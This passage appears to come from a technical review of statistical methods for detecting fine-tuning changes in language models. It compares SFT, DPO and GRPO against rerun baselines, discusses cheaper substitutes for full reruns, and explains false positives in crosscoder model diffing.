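where *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to a call, *π*₀ is the base model's probability, σ is the logistic function, and *β* was 0.1. The loss falls as the correct call gains probability relative to the wrong one. An untrained model has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The first four runs ended between 0.620 and 0.653, so they had learned to prefer the correct calls, but only slightly.

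The reinforcement learning method was *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Here the score measured correctness.

| | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 900 examples | 398 pairs | The model's own scored answers |
| Weights trained | LoRA adapter (0.37% of parameters) | Adapter of the same size | All |
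| Steps | 29 | 12, 29 or 60 | 100 to 300 |
| Runs | 4, plus one trained earlier | 4 at 12 steps; 4 more measured at both 29 and 60 | 5 usable |

The researchers had to build the preference pairs twice. In the first version, every "wrong" answer was a passage of the model's reasoning, averaging 400 characters, while the correct calls averaged 76. Training on those pairs would have taught the model to skip its reasoning rather than to choose the right call. The pairs met the preregistered condition, which required only that the two answers differ. The researchers noticed the problem before training any runs and rebuilt the pairs from the same 900 prompts. They dropped 273 prompts because the base model already gave the correct call and 229 because it gave no call, which left 398.

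### Supervised fine-tuning

In the table below, each band and its contrasts come from graphs built on one type of processor.

| Training | Distances between reruns | Contrasts with the base | Contrasts outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 4 reruns | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, 20 reruns | 0.0298–0.0390 | 0.0571–0.0635 | 20 of 20 |
| SFT of all weights | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
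| SFT of Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

The SFT result doesn't depend on fine details, because even the smallest contrast is 1.5 times the largest distance between reruns. The fifth contrast in the first row is for the model the researchers trained first and meant to audit. Its *z*-score is −17.8 on their similarity scale, but with four reruns the probability bound is still 1/5.

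After submitting the paper, Chen and colleagues trained more reruns, for a total of 20. Before doing so, they wrote down which conclusion each possible outcome would support. The band became about two and a half times as wide, which shows how much four runs can understate the range. All 20 contrasts were still outside the band. This lowers the bound to 1/21, though calculating it still means treating the base model as one more run.

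Training all the weights instead of an adapter moved the model about five times as far from the base. The smallest contrast was 2.4 times the largest rerun distance, so the detection isn't specific to adapters.

The test on Llama-3.1-8B used a different base model and a different family of feature dictionaries. The researchers fixed the layers, the recipe, the number of seeds and the decision rule before they had any Llama results. All four contrasts were outside the band, and the nearest was 1.72 times the band's maximum. The researchers first built the base graph on an A100 processor and the run graphs on H200s. When they rebuilt all the graphs on one H200, the contrasts rose by about 0.001 and the conclusion stayed the same.

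Two runs that trained all the weights share over 80% of their changed edges, as measured by the inner-product method from the previous section, while two adapter runs share about 70%. If each run had a 50% chance of changing each of certain edges and never changed any others, the overlap would be 50%.

### Preference training and the withdrawn dose effect

By the same calculation, two DPO runs share 51% to 55% of their changed edges, depending on the number of steps. Edges near the cutoff would produce a similar overlap even if training had no consistent effect, but so could a mixture of consistent and rare changes.

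The counts are just as ambiguous. Chen and colleagues had registered a rule that DPO would count as detected only if all four contrasts were outside the band, and this did not happen at any number of steps. They had also required a manipulation check, so that a negative result would not just mean the training had done nothing. The distance from the base had to exceed the width of the SFT band. It was about six times that width, but the check is weak because a change of processor alone moves the graph about as far.

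With every graph built on the H200, three contrasts fell outside the band at 12 steps, one at 29 and three at 60. The submitted version of the paper had reported none, two and all four, which looked like a dose effect, in which longer preference training gradually separates a model from its reruns. But in that version the base graph came from one type of processor and the run graphs from others. The researchers withdrew the claim after rebuilding the graphs.

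The contrasts had changed very little. At 60 steps, for example, they ranged from 0.0340 to 0.0359 in the old graphs and from 0.0317 to 0.0367 in the new ones. The count changed because it depends on which side of the band's edge each contrast falls, and all of them were close to that edge. The counts alone would not show that the average displacement was nearly the same at all three doses (0.0327, 0.0329 and 0.0342), even though the longest training had five times as many steps as the shortest.

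The processor can affect other kinds of measurement too. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics? (2026)*, a study of protein language models, reports two runs of one analysis that scored −0.064 and 0.623. When the researchers reran the same code with the same inputs and seed, an older V100 processor reproduced the first score exactly, and a newer H100 reproduced the second.

Even without the processor problem, four runs would not have been conclusive, because the bound for two or more contrasts outside the band is 0.20. Choosing the most striking count from the three doses would make a false alarm even more likely. Chen and colleagues therefore report all three counts and call none of them a detection.

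Reruns show how much a recipe's results vary by chance. A control that removes the preference signal could help show whether the preferences themselves matter. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* includes a DPO run in which the better and worse answers are swapped in a random half of the pairs, so the model sees the same text but gets no consistent preference to learn. On pairs it had not trained on, this control chose the better answer 51% of the time, compared with 65% and 74% for two normal runs. If a normal DPO model differed from its base no more than this control did, the difference would give no reason to credit the preferences.

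### Comparing fine-tuning with preference training directly

The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't need a band because the two sets of runs don't overlap. At 29 steps, the four SFT runs were 0.0571 to 0.0615 from the base, and the four DPO runs were 0.0317 to 0.0356. The gap between these ranges is about five times the width of the wider one, and the SFT runs moved 1.8 times as far on average. With four runs of each recipe, the bound for complete separation is 1/35, which the researchers calculated after seeing the data.

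The four DPO runs with separately shuffled data ended up at 0.0330 to 0.0340, also far from the SFT range, so the fixed data order in the other DPO runs does not explain the gap.

The comparison doesn't establish whether the difference comes from the training objective. SFT used a learning rate ten times that of DPO, which would move the weights further at each step under any objective. SFT also used dropout and different training data. Nikolich and colleagues found that the learning rate changes the direction of the weight change as well as its size, so rescaling the distances wouldn't correct for it.

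The DPO runs at 60 steps make it unlikely that DPO merely stopped too early, but they don't rule out that its learning rate was too low. The DPO displacements are no larger than the shift caused by a change of processor, so a growing effect may not show in the graph until it exceeds the disturbance near the cutoff. DPO might have exceeded that disturbance at ten times the learning rate. The result therefore supports a claim about two particular recipes, which is also how Chen and colleagues describe it.

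### Reinforcement learning

None of the five GRPO contrasts was outside the band. One GRPO model was 0.0338 from the base, closer than any two of the trained models were to each other. We would expect this if the runs scatter around the base with little shared shift. Displacement also did not grow between steps 100 and 300 of a single run.

The model had nevertheless learned its task. On 100 held-out function-calling problems, accuracy rose from 53% for the base model to about 89%, a gain of 36 percentage points (95% interval 21 to 50). A model can't improve this much without changing internally, so the result must be a failure to detect the change.

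Direct measurements also show that GRPO changed the model. On general text, the average change in activations had a size of 25.5, compared with 41.9 for SFT. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models (2026)* found measurable weight changes in several other small models, mainly in the attention and MLP matrices, which make up most of a language model. The changes were much larger after training on school mathematics than after training on science questions or programming. They may still be small compared with those from SFT. When Nikolich and colleagues trained adapters with both methods, GRPO changed the weights about a tenth as much as SFT did.

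The graph could have missed a shared shift smaller than the variation specific to each run, especially because the mixed GRPO band was too wide. On this band, a contrast had to exceed the average rerun distance by about 0.0023, or roughly a dozen replaced edges, to reach an absolute *z* of 2. This small threshold applies only to the excess over rerun noise, so it does not bound the whole effect of the training.

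Other measures were inconclusive. With three alternatives to the graph, including the plain distance between activations, one of the five GRPO contrasts was outside its own band.

Chen and colleagues planned an equivalence test, with a margin fixed in advance, that could have supported a claim that the change was small. The test required four runs of equal length, but one stopped before step 300, so they made no claim of equivalence. The three comparable runs were on average 0.0373 from the base and 0.0373 from one another. This agreement would also be expected if the graph reflected only the disturbance near its cutoff.

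### Why the results don't show that GRPO learned more while changing less

GRPO raised accuracy by 36 points with no detectable internal change, while SFT raised it by only 11 points and caused a large internal change. Chen and colleagues made this contrast the main claim of an earlier draft of their paper, but later withdrew it.

With 100 test problems, the 95% interval for the SFT model's accuracy gain runs from −3 to 24 points, so SFT may not have improved accuracy at all. Because the gain could be zero, the draft's claim that it was a third of GRPO's means little.

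The larger problem is that the researchers tested accuracy on function-calling prompts but measured displacement on general text. A model could change how it handles function calls while treating ordinary text much as before. They therefore repeated the displacement measurement on function-calling prompts, using SFT as a positive control because its effect on general text was already clear.

The control failed because SFT had a *z* of −1.06 on the function-calling prompts, well within the noise. Distances between reruns varied so much on these prompts that a contrast would have had to exceed their average by 0.081 to reach a *z* of 2 in magnitude, while the SFT effect on general text was only 0.025. Because the measure couldn't detect SFT on these prompts, it couldn't show that GRPO left the model unchanged on them, and the researchers drew no conclusion from it either way.

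Two other studies also report that SFT changes models more than reinforcement learning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that SFT quickly adds specialised features, whereas reinforcement learning makes more restrained changes that largely preserve the base model's features. Chen and colleagues also cite Rojas Nunez and others (2026), who found that SFT disrupted a model's attention heads more than a variant of GRPO did. This agreement makes the direction of the difference more credible, but neither study compared the size of the difference with the variation between reruns.

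### Where the fine-tuning change lands

To see what a change outside the band consists of, Chen and colleagues looked for edges that were in the base graph and in all six of the original GRPO graphs but missing from the SFT graph. Requiring an edge to remain after six other training runs excludes many of the nearly tied edges that any disturbance could displace. The 138 edges that met these criteria together carried 0.78% of the base graph's weight.

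Of the 138 edges, 86 fed a single feature in the later layer, and these carried 63% of the lost weight. This feature is a *hub*, meaning it has unusually many connections. It responds to numbers, blank space and markup, and is active on 62% of all tokens. The sending features that lost the most weight were also very common, active on function words and standard phrases such as cookie notices. By contrast, the 124 edges that only the SFT graph gained were spread over many features.

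A hub has many edges, so it will lose many by chance. This one received 2,061 of the base graph's 10,000 edges, so if SFT had removed edges at random, about 28 of the 138 lost edges would have led to it. In fact 86 did, about three times as many. The comparison is rough, because edges near the cutoff drop out most easily and the hub may have more than its share of those. The analysis also used only one SFT graph, so it doesn't show whether every SFT run loses the same edges.

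The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have taught the model to give less weight to standard phrases. To test whether the lost edges reflected a weaker influence on the hub, they removed the contributions of the sending features and measured the hub's activity. It rose by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model. The sending features were therefore suppressing the hub, although they tended to be active at the same time as it. Fine-tuning had not weakened this influence, even though the edges were lost.

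### The causal test

A second test asked whether the features that SFT had brought into the graph did more work in the SFT model than in the base. Chen and colleagues registered the analysis in advance and ran it on 4,816 prompts that they had not used to build the graphs. It had four steps:

1. Find the layer-14 features with edges in the SFT graph but none in the base graph. Call this set *S*. Find the features for which the reverse is true, and call this set *B*. With 10,000 edges, *S* had 213 features and *B* had 206.
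2. In each model, replace the contributions of one set with those from a different prompt, and measure how far the prediction of the next token moves. Write Δ(model, set) for the average shift.
3. Check that each set moves the prediction of its own model more than a random set of the same size and similar frequency does. If either set fails, stop.
4. Compute *J* = [Δ(SFT, *S*) − Δ(SFT, *B*)] − [Δ(base, *S*) − Δ(base, *B*)].

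If *J* is positive, the SFT-specific features matter more in the SFT model than in the base model, relative to the base-specific ones. Features that are equally important in both models cancel out. The researchers repeated the test with graphs of three sizes and required the same outcome at all three.

| Edges kept | Effect of *S* in the SFT model, relative to random features | Effect of *B* in the base model, relative to random features | *J* |
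|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 times | 0.3 times | Not computed, because *B* failed the check |
| 5,000 | 22 times | 2.0 times | −0.027 |
| 10,000 | 12 times | 7.9 times | −0.016 |

The SFT-specific features clearly affect the model's output, though averages overstate their effect on a typical prompt. With 10,000 edges, the ratio of means was 12, while the ratio of medians was 3.5. But these features were already important before fine-tuning. In the 5,000-edge test, replacing them shifted the prediction by 0.55 nats (a unit of information) in the SFT model and 0.58 nats in the base model.

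*J* was negative in the two tests that passed the check, though it would be expected to be positive if fine-tuning had given these features a new role. Both values differed significantly from zero, but each was only about 5% of the effect it was meant to explain. The results for the three graph sizes didn't agree, so the registered verdict was "mixed". The researchers had committed to a sentence for that verdict saying that the test did not resolve the question, but they reported the negative direction instead and disclosed the departure.

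Before the full test, they had found several errors through a trial run on 100 prompts. For example, they had taken the SFT-specific features from one fine-tuned model but tested them in another with a different seed. Their program also labelled every result other than a positive *J* as "no difference", even when *J* was clearly negative. Repeating the mismatched test on all 4,816 prompts gave almost the same *J*, so the mismatch had not caused the negative sign.

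After this test, Chen and colleagues stopped calling the effect "rewiring". They claim that SFT changes which features are active together by more than reruns do, but they don't claim that it changes how the model computes its answers.

### How far the results extend

The SFT data may have made detection unusually easy. All 900 examples were about function calling, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences (2025)* found that training on such a narrow subject biases the activations even on unrelated text. In one example, the activations of a model trained on precise baking techniques pointed to words such as "cake", whatever text it was given. Chen and colleagues accept that their SFT result may be a bias of this kind. According to them, the same work found that mixing general text into the training data largely removes it. A broader fine-tuning dataset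 could therefore produce a smaller contrast relative to its reruns.

The DPO and GRPO recipes were light, so their weak results may not carry over to commercial training. The published Tülu 3 checkpoints give some idea of the effect of heavier training. The SFT stage displaced the graph by 0.33, and the DPO stage by a further 0.20. Two alternative reinforcement-learning stages, both starting from the DPO checkpoint, added 0.04 and 0.09. The order is the same as in the small model, but here DPO caused a large displacement. Without reruns, we can't tell how much of each figure is due to chance. The only available reference is the distance of 0.097 between the two reinforcement-learning models, which reflects differences in algorithm and recipe as well as chance.

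Only the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model went through all three kinds of training with reruns. All the detections come from general text. The SFT result has the broadest support, with 20 reruns, a second base model, full-weight training and five different measures. No conclusion about preference training or reinforcement learning has comparable support.

The researchers have released the graphs and the code that computes the statistics, so others can check the numbers without training anything. They can't repeat every measurement, because the model from one GRPO run no longer exists. As of October 2026, the researchers themselves have made the only known corrections to the study.

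## Baselines when repeating the training costs too much

Repeating a short fine-tuning run takes little computing time. Chen and colleagues put the total for their main results at about 35 GPU-hours, a rough estimate that may leave out the reinforcement-learning runs. Pretraining takes far more. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model ten times with different starting weights. Each run used 256 A100 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 GPU-hours, which is more than 400 times Chen and colleagues' total.

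Because training is so expensive, researchers often train each configuration only once. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) both give computing cost as the reason for their single runs. These examples reflect research budgets and don't show how many full runs a company makes of its largest model.

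An analyst who can't repeat the whole training has five cheaper substitutes:

| Substitute | Extra training | Likely error in the band | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat only the last stage | One short run per rerun | Too narrow, if the two models also differ in earlier stages | Repeat the last stage from a second, separately trained starting point |
| Branch late from one run | The rest of the run, once per branch | Usually too narrow | Branch earlier and see whether the spread grows |
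| Repeat at small scale | Full runs of a small model | Unknown | Predict the spread at the next size, then measure it |
| Compare nearby checkpoints of one run | None | Either direction | Change the spacing between the checkpoints |
| Use a public suite of repeated runs | None, or fine-tuning only | Unknown | See how much the spread varies between recipes in the suite |

If the budget allows one full rerun, it can test any of these substitutes. If the two full runs differ by much more than the substitute's range, the substitute is too narrow.

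### Repeating only the last stage

Reruns of the last training stage all inherit the same earlier training, including anything unusual about it. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, varies the seed of its final stage from one shared checkpoint, and acknowledges that this does not measure variation in the full pipeline. Four runs of the earlier stages had accuracies of 0.665, 0.665, 0.670 and 0.699 on trivia questions. The shared checkpoint scored 0.699, so it was apparently the best of the four. Every final-stage rerun therefore started about three points above a typical result, and adding more of them would not have revealed this.

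Repeating only the fine-tuning can miss most of the run-to-run variation. Sellam and colleagues trained five pronoun-resolution models on each of their pretrained BERTs and averaged the gender-bias correlation for each BERT. The averages varied by about ±0.11. If the pretraining run had made no difference, averages of five would have varied by only ±0.05. They then trained 25 more pronoun models on some of the same BERTs, and one BERT still differed clearly from the others.

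Chang and colleagues found that how reliable a ranking of jailbreaks appeared depended on which stage of training was rerun. They compared jailbreak templates, which are fixed wordings that can be put around any harmful request. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed only 2.2% of the time on a second model with the same base, but 25.3% of the time on a model from another pretraining run on the same data. An analyst with only post-training reruns would have thought such a lead almost certain to hold.

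Their figures also suggest that repeating only post-training helps less than repeating pretraining too. One model's average non-refusal rate estimates the average for its data recipe with a standard error of 3.44 points. Averaging three models from separate pretraining runs reduces this to 1.99. Averaging three post-training reruns of one base would reduce it only to about 3.0, if pretraining and post-training contribute in the ratio of 32 to 19 that Chang and colleagues estimated. The 3.0 is this reference's own calculation, and the ratio is uncertain.

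### Branching late from one run

*Metadata Conditioning* tests this substitute on a 1.6-billion-parameter model. The researchers took the checkpoint at 90% of pretraining and finished the run three times, each time on a separate set of text. The average benchmark scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Individual benchmarks varied more, with scores on a test of common-sense questions ranging from 63.1 to 64.8.

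The branches trained on different texts, whereas reruns of one recipe would see the same texts in a different order. The different texts add some variation, but sharing the first 90% of training probably removes more. Chang and colleagues' same-seed pretraining runs had largely separated within the first 4% of the steps, long before a branch at 90%.

Full reruns in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, a standard deviation of about 0.25. This is two and a half times the standard deviation for the late branches, which weakly suggests that late branches understate run-to-run variation. The evidence is weak because the models and benchmarks differ and each standard deviation comes from only three runs.

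### Repeating at small scale

Extrapolating from small models requires knowing how run-to-run variation changes with size, and the available measurements do not agree on a direction.

| Study | Size | Measure of variation between runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 150M | Drop in the correlation of jailbreak profiles after a new pretraining run | 0.204 |
| | 300M | Same | 0.211 |
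| | 1B | Same | 0.171 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.7B (Qwen) | Distance between graphs of fine-tuning reruns | 0.034–0.038 |
| | 8B (Llama) | Same | 0.022–0.026 |

Chang and colleagues' results can't support a claim about frontier models, because the trend with model size depends on which results are used. A straight line through the first two, with size on a logarithmic scale, rises slightly and predicts about 0.22 at one billion parameters, but the measured value was 0.171. A line through the last two falls to zero at about 170 billion parameters. This would mean that a second pretraining run at that size makes no difference to which jailbreaks work, which is hard to believe. Each result also rests on just three pretraining runs, and the published intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

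Chen and colleagues' reruns differed less from each other in the larger model, but that model came from a different family and they measured it with a different type of feature dictionary. Either could explain the smaller variation.

Benchmark scores show no clearer trend, partly because the variation between runs depends so much on the benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when only the starting weights changed. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, were relatively stable. In Madaan and colleagues' ten larger models, HellaSwag scores had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points at the end of training. Scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, had a standard deviation of 1.75 points in the same models.

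Madaan and colleagues found that the spread between runs stayed fairly constant as their models improved during training. They suggest that their estimates may carry over to longer training, but whether they carry over to larger models is a separate question.

Small runs can also miss rare failures, such as the sudden jumps in loss that appeared only at the largest PolyPythias size.

### Using checkpoints from a single run

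*Signal and Noise* (2025) considers four ways to measure the noise in a benchmark score: changing the starting weights, changing the data order, comparing checkpoints across a whole run, and comparing only the last few checkpoints. It uses the fourth method because that requires no extra training. The noise is the standard deviation of the final checkpoints' scores, divided by their average.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining* reports variation both between seeds and between checkpoints for one configuration. Its method, a short phase of training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining, raised average scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with three seeds. The reported standard deviation between checkpoints was 0.5 points, which overstates the variation between seeds but is still small enough to support the conclusion that the method raises average scores. On a grammar test, however, the apparent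 effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a single run could have suggested either that the method helped or that it didn't.

Neighbouring checkpoints are harder to justify as a substitute for repeated runs when measuring internal distances. They share nearly all their history and the same internal coordinates, so they can be much closer together than two separate runs. If the model is still learning, the distance between them also includes real progress, which makes the band too wide. An analyst can detect this by comparing checkpoints that are further apart, since progress accumulates with the number of steps.

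The co-activation graphs of two nearby checkpoints might be as far apart as those of two reruns simply because any small disturbance reorders the edges near the cutoff. Agreement between the two distances would therefore not show that checkpoints are a good substitute for reruns.

Estimating a benchmark's sampling error also takes only one run, but the estimate is not a reliable guide to training variation either. For HellaSwag, Madaan and colleagues' 95% interval was ±0.93 points, while the standard deviation between seeds, averaged over training, was 0.21. The seeds varied less than the interval suggests, partly because every model answered the same questions. In the Greek fine-tuning experiment, training variation was larger than the sampling error.

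### Using public suites of repeated runs

Reusing public suites such as DataDecide and PolyPythias saves a lot of compute. Based on the compute used in Chang and colleagues' own reruns, pretraining the 75 DataDecide models again would have taken about 56,000 GPU-hours, while post-training all 150 of their models took about 4,500.

A band from a suite is still a borrowed baseline, but a suite with many recipes lets an analyst measure the error from borrowing within it. Across DataDecide's 25 data recipes, the drop in correlation after a new pretraining run ranged from 0.145 to 0.209, with an average of 0.173. Using the average for any one of these recipes would have given an error of less than a fifth of the actual drop. That is some reason to borrow the average for a model trained on another recipe with the same size, architecture and training length, but not for a commercial model that differs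 in all three.

Suites are more useful for testing a method before spending money on it. If a measure can't distinguish the difference between two data recipes in DataDecide from the difference between two seeds of one recipe, it is unlikely to do so on a model with no reruns.

### One checkpoint per stage: Tülu 3

The public Tülu 3 pipeline is the usual situation for an outside analyst. Its developers published one model after SFT, one after DPO, and two alternative reinforcement-learning models, one trained with GRPO and the other with PPO, an older algorithm. Chen and colleagues measured how many graph edges each step preserved:

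| Comparison | Edge overlap | Displacement | Share of edges replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 0.669 | 0.331 | 20% |
| SFT to DPO | 0.796 | 0.204 | 11% |
| DPO to PPO | 0.958 | 0.042 | 2% |
| DPO to GRPO | 0.906 | 0.094 | 5% |
| PPO model and GRPO model | 0.903 | 0.097 | 5% |

The last row is the only reference, although its two runs are not true reruns. Neither reinforcement-learning step exceeds it, so neither counts as detected. Even if both steps had exceeded it, the probability bound for two runs could not be below 1/3.

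The overlap between the two runs is similarly uninformative. They share about 200 changed edges per 10,000 by the calculation used earlier for reruns. That is nearly half of the PPO model's changes, but edges near the cutoff could produce that much overlap by chance.

The SFT and DPO steps are 3.4 and 2.1 times as large as the reference, but the reference comes from a different stage. For the DPO step to be within rerun noise, two reruns of the DPO stage would have to differ by at least 0.204. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments on general text, reruns of the noisiest recipe, SFT of all the weights in the small Qwen model, differed by up to 0.126. The DPO step is therefore probably more than noise, but this judgement relies on a baseline from other training runs and doesn't include a probability.

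The order of the steps stayed the same when Chen and colleagues changed how they scaled the activations for the feature dictionary. The overlap for the SFT step rose from 0.669 to 0.697, and the overlaps for the later steps changed by no more than 0.001.

They looked for a second public DPO model and found only a reward model, which scores answers, built on the first. They estimate that repeating the DPO stage two or three times would take tens of GPU-hours on multi-processor machines. This was beyond their budget but is far less compute than pretraining needs. If Tülu 3's developers released three more runs, outsiders would have a four-run band for that stage.

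### Eight runs to spend

Suppose a developer has enough compute for eight fine-tuning runs from one base model. If each run uses as much compute as Chang and colleagues' post-training, the eight runs take about 240 GPU-hours, a third of what it takes to repeat pretraining once for the same one-billion-parameter model. The developer can repeat one recipe eight times or run two recipes four times each.

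| Question | Eight runs of one recipe | Four runs of each recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Did the recipe change the model by more than its reruns differ? | 1/9 | 1/5 for each recipe |
| Do the two recipes move the model by different distances? | No answer | 1/35 |
| Do the runs of a recipe share any change, if their noise is symmetric? | 1/128 | 1/8 for each recipe |

The fractions are the smallest probability bounds each design can reach. Multiplying the two values of 1/5 is not valid because both recipes start from the same base, and an unusual base would affect both results.

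If a new recipe is meant to replace an old one, four runs of each is the better choice. Eight is also the smallest total number of runs that can give a p-value below the conventional 0.05 in this comparison, since the lowest possible p-value with four runs against three is 2/35, or 0.057.

If there is no second recipe to compare, eight repeats give a better estimate of the band and of the change that all runs share, though 1/9 is weak evidence by itself. For preference training, the developer could instead use four of the runs as controls with randomly swapped preferences. If every normal run ended further from the base than every control, the result would have a bound of 1/35 and would support the more specific claim that the preferences themselves affected how far the model moved.

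## Judging single features rather than the total difference

The tests so far reduce the difference between two checkpoints to a single distance. This distance can miss a change in a few features, because every feature adds to it and most add only noise.

Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 features, and each run moves every feature away from the base by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance from the base to a run then averages 32,768, with a standard deviation of 256. Now suppose the training also raises one feature by 10 in every run. Measured on that feature alone, the shift is ten standard deviations. But it adds only 100 to the average squared distance, less than half of that distance's standard deviation. Two reruns have an average squared distance of 65,536, so the total difference between the base and a run, which averages 32,868,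 is still well within run-to-run variation.

A change that appears only on rare inputs is even easier to miss. Chen and colleagues built their graphs from the last token of each of 500 passages. A feature that responds to one token in 100,000 has about a 0.5% chance of being active on at least one of those 500 tokens. Analysts therefore also use tools that list which individual features changed.

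### Crosscoders

A crosscoder reads two models' activations on the same text and produces one list of feature strengths. It then has a separate decoder for each model, which turns the list back into that model's activations. Every feature therefore has two directions, *d*₀ in the base and *d*₁ in the new model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), classify features by the relative length of these directions:

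*R* = ‖*d*₁‖ / (‖*d*₀‖ + ‖*d*₁‖)

A feature with *R* near 0.5 is shared by both models. If *R* is near 1, the feature helps reconstruct only the new model, and if near 0, only the base. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues called a feature exclusive to one model if *R* was above 0.95 or below 0.05. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses the same kind of ratio to follow features across the checkpoints of a pretraining run.

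Many of the features exclusive to the new model are hard to interpret, so they are not a reliable list of what the training added. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of small Claude models, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. They think this happens because the dictionary has limited space. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so an exclusive feature has to be active more often to be worth including.

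The two models also had almost equal numbers of exclusive features, with similar content. This may be because fine-tuning changed when existing features were active. In artificial data, features that often appeared in one model without the other were identified as exclusive features in both models, so an "exclusive" feature may be an old concept in a slightly different context.

### How an old feature can look new

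Minder and colleagues traced two further kinds of false positive to the standard training objective. This objective penalises reconstruction error, and it also penalises each feature by its strength multiplied by ‖*d*₀‖ + ‖*d*₁‖.

In *complete shrinkage*, the base model has the concept but uses it more weakly. Shortening *d*₀ to zero can reduce the penalty more than it increases reconstruction error, so the concept disappears from the base model's decoder and remains in its reconstruction error.

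In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder uses two exclusive features, one for each model, to represent a concept that both models share. A single shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models has a penalty of 2 per unit of strength. Two exclusive features of length 1 have the same total penalty, so using a shared feature does not lower the penalty. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-exclusive and chat-exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

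Their check, *latent scaling*, measures how much of a supposedly new feature is present in the base. For each model, it finds the multiple *β* that minimises

Σ ‖*β* · *f*(*x*) · *d*₁ − *y*(*x*)‖²

where *f*(*x*) is the feature's strength on text *x*. When *y* is the reconstruction error, the fit can reveal complete shrinkage. When *y* is the reconstruction itself, it can reveal latent decoupling. The analyst divides the *β* for the base by the *β* for the new model. Minder and colleagues accepted a feature as specific to the chat model if this ratio was below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

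They applied the check to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed. Most of the chat-only features found by a version called BatchTopK passed. Instead of penalizing the length of the directions, BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts.

The labels from BatchTopK also predicted which features mattered for the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most lopsided lengths, added either the more or the less lopsided half to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Adding the more lopsided half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions at the start of an answer, compared with 6% for the less lopsided half. In the standard crosscoder, lopsided lengths did not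 identify the more useful features.

A feature can pass latent scaling without being new. Minder and colleagues cannot use the check to distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that has become active on different texts. Latent scaling also compares only two checkpoints, so it cannot show whether another run of the same recipe would produce the feature.

### Finding more changes at the price of more false alarms

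Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model in advance. Features in one model's part are exclusive by design, because they cannot contribute to reconstructing the other model. They tested this design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of the two models. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but generally produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts labelled as exclusive, and others matched no concept.

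Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because an auditor can discard a false alarm after further tests but can't investigate a feature that the tool never listed. Comparing a Llama and a Qwen model, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening each feature had the expected effect on its own model and almost none on the other. They report that most features labelled exclusive did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour.

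In this design, the analyst sets the number of exclusive features in the dictionary beforehand, so that number is not evidence of how much two models differ. It would be the same for two runs of one training recipe.

Small changes from narrow fine-tuning pose the opposite problem. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain that a crosscoder has only a limited number of active features for each text, and most of these are frequent shared features. They add a term to the objective that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations using only non-shared features. They then test whether strengthening or weakening each of the three non-shared features whose lengths are most unequal between the two models changes the model's behaviour.

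Ranking features by how much they differ between two checkpoints always puts some features at the top, even when the checkpoints are reruns of the same training recipe. Testing whether a feature changes the model's behaviour gives better evidence, but it shows only that the feature affects this checkpoint, not that the recipe would produce the feature again.

### The missing comparison between reruns

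As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a crosscoder trained on two reruns of the same recipe. Chen and colleagues point out that run-to-run variation could also be measured for crosscoder features, but they did not measure it. A simple control would be to train one crosscoder on the base model and a fine-tuned run, train another on two fine-tuned runs of the same recipe, and compare how many features exclusive to one model pass the latent scaling test in each.

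The closest published case is *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares two models trained separately from scratch, though they have different architectures and so are not reruns. The standard crosscoder overestimated how much the models shared, and some of its "shared" features pointed in opposite directions in the two models. A crosscoder trained on two pretraining runs might therefore miss real differences as well as show false ones.

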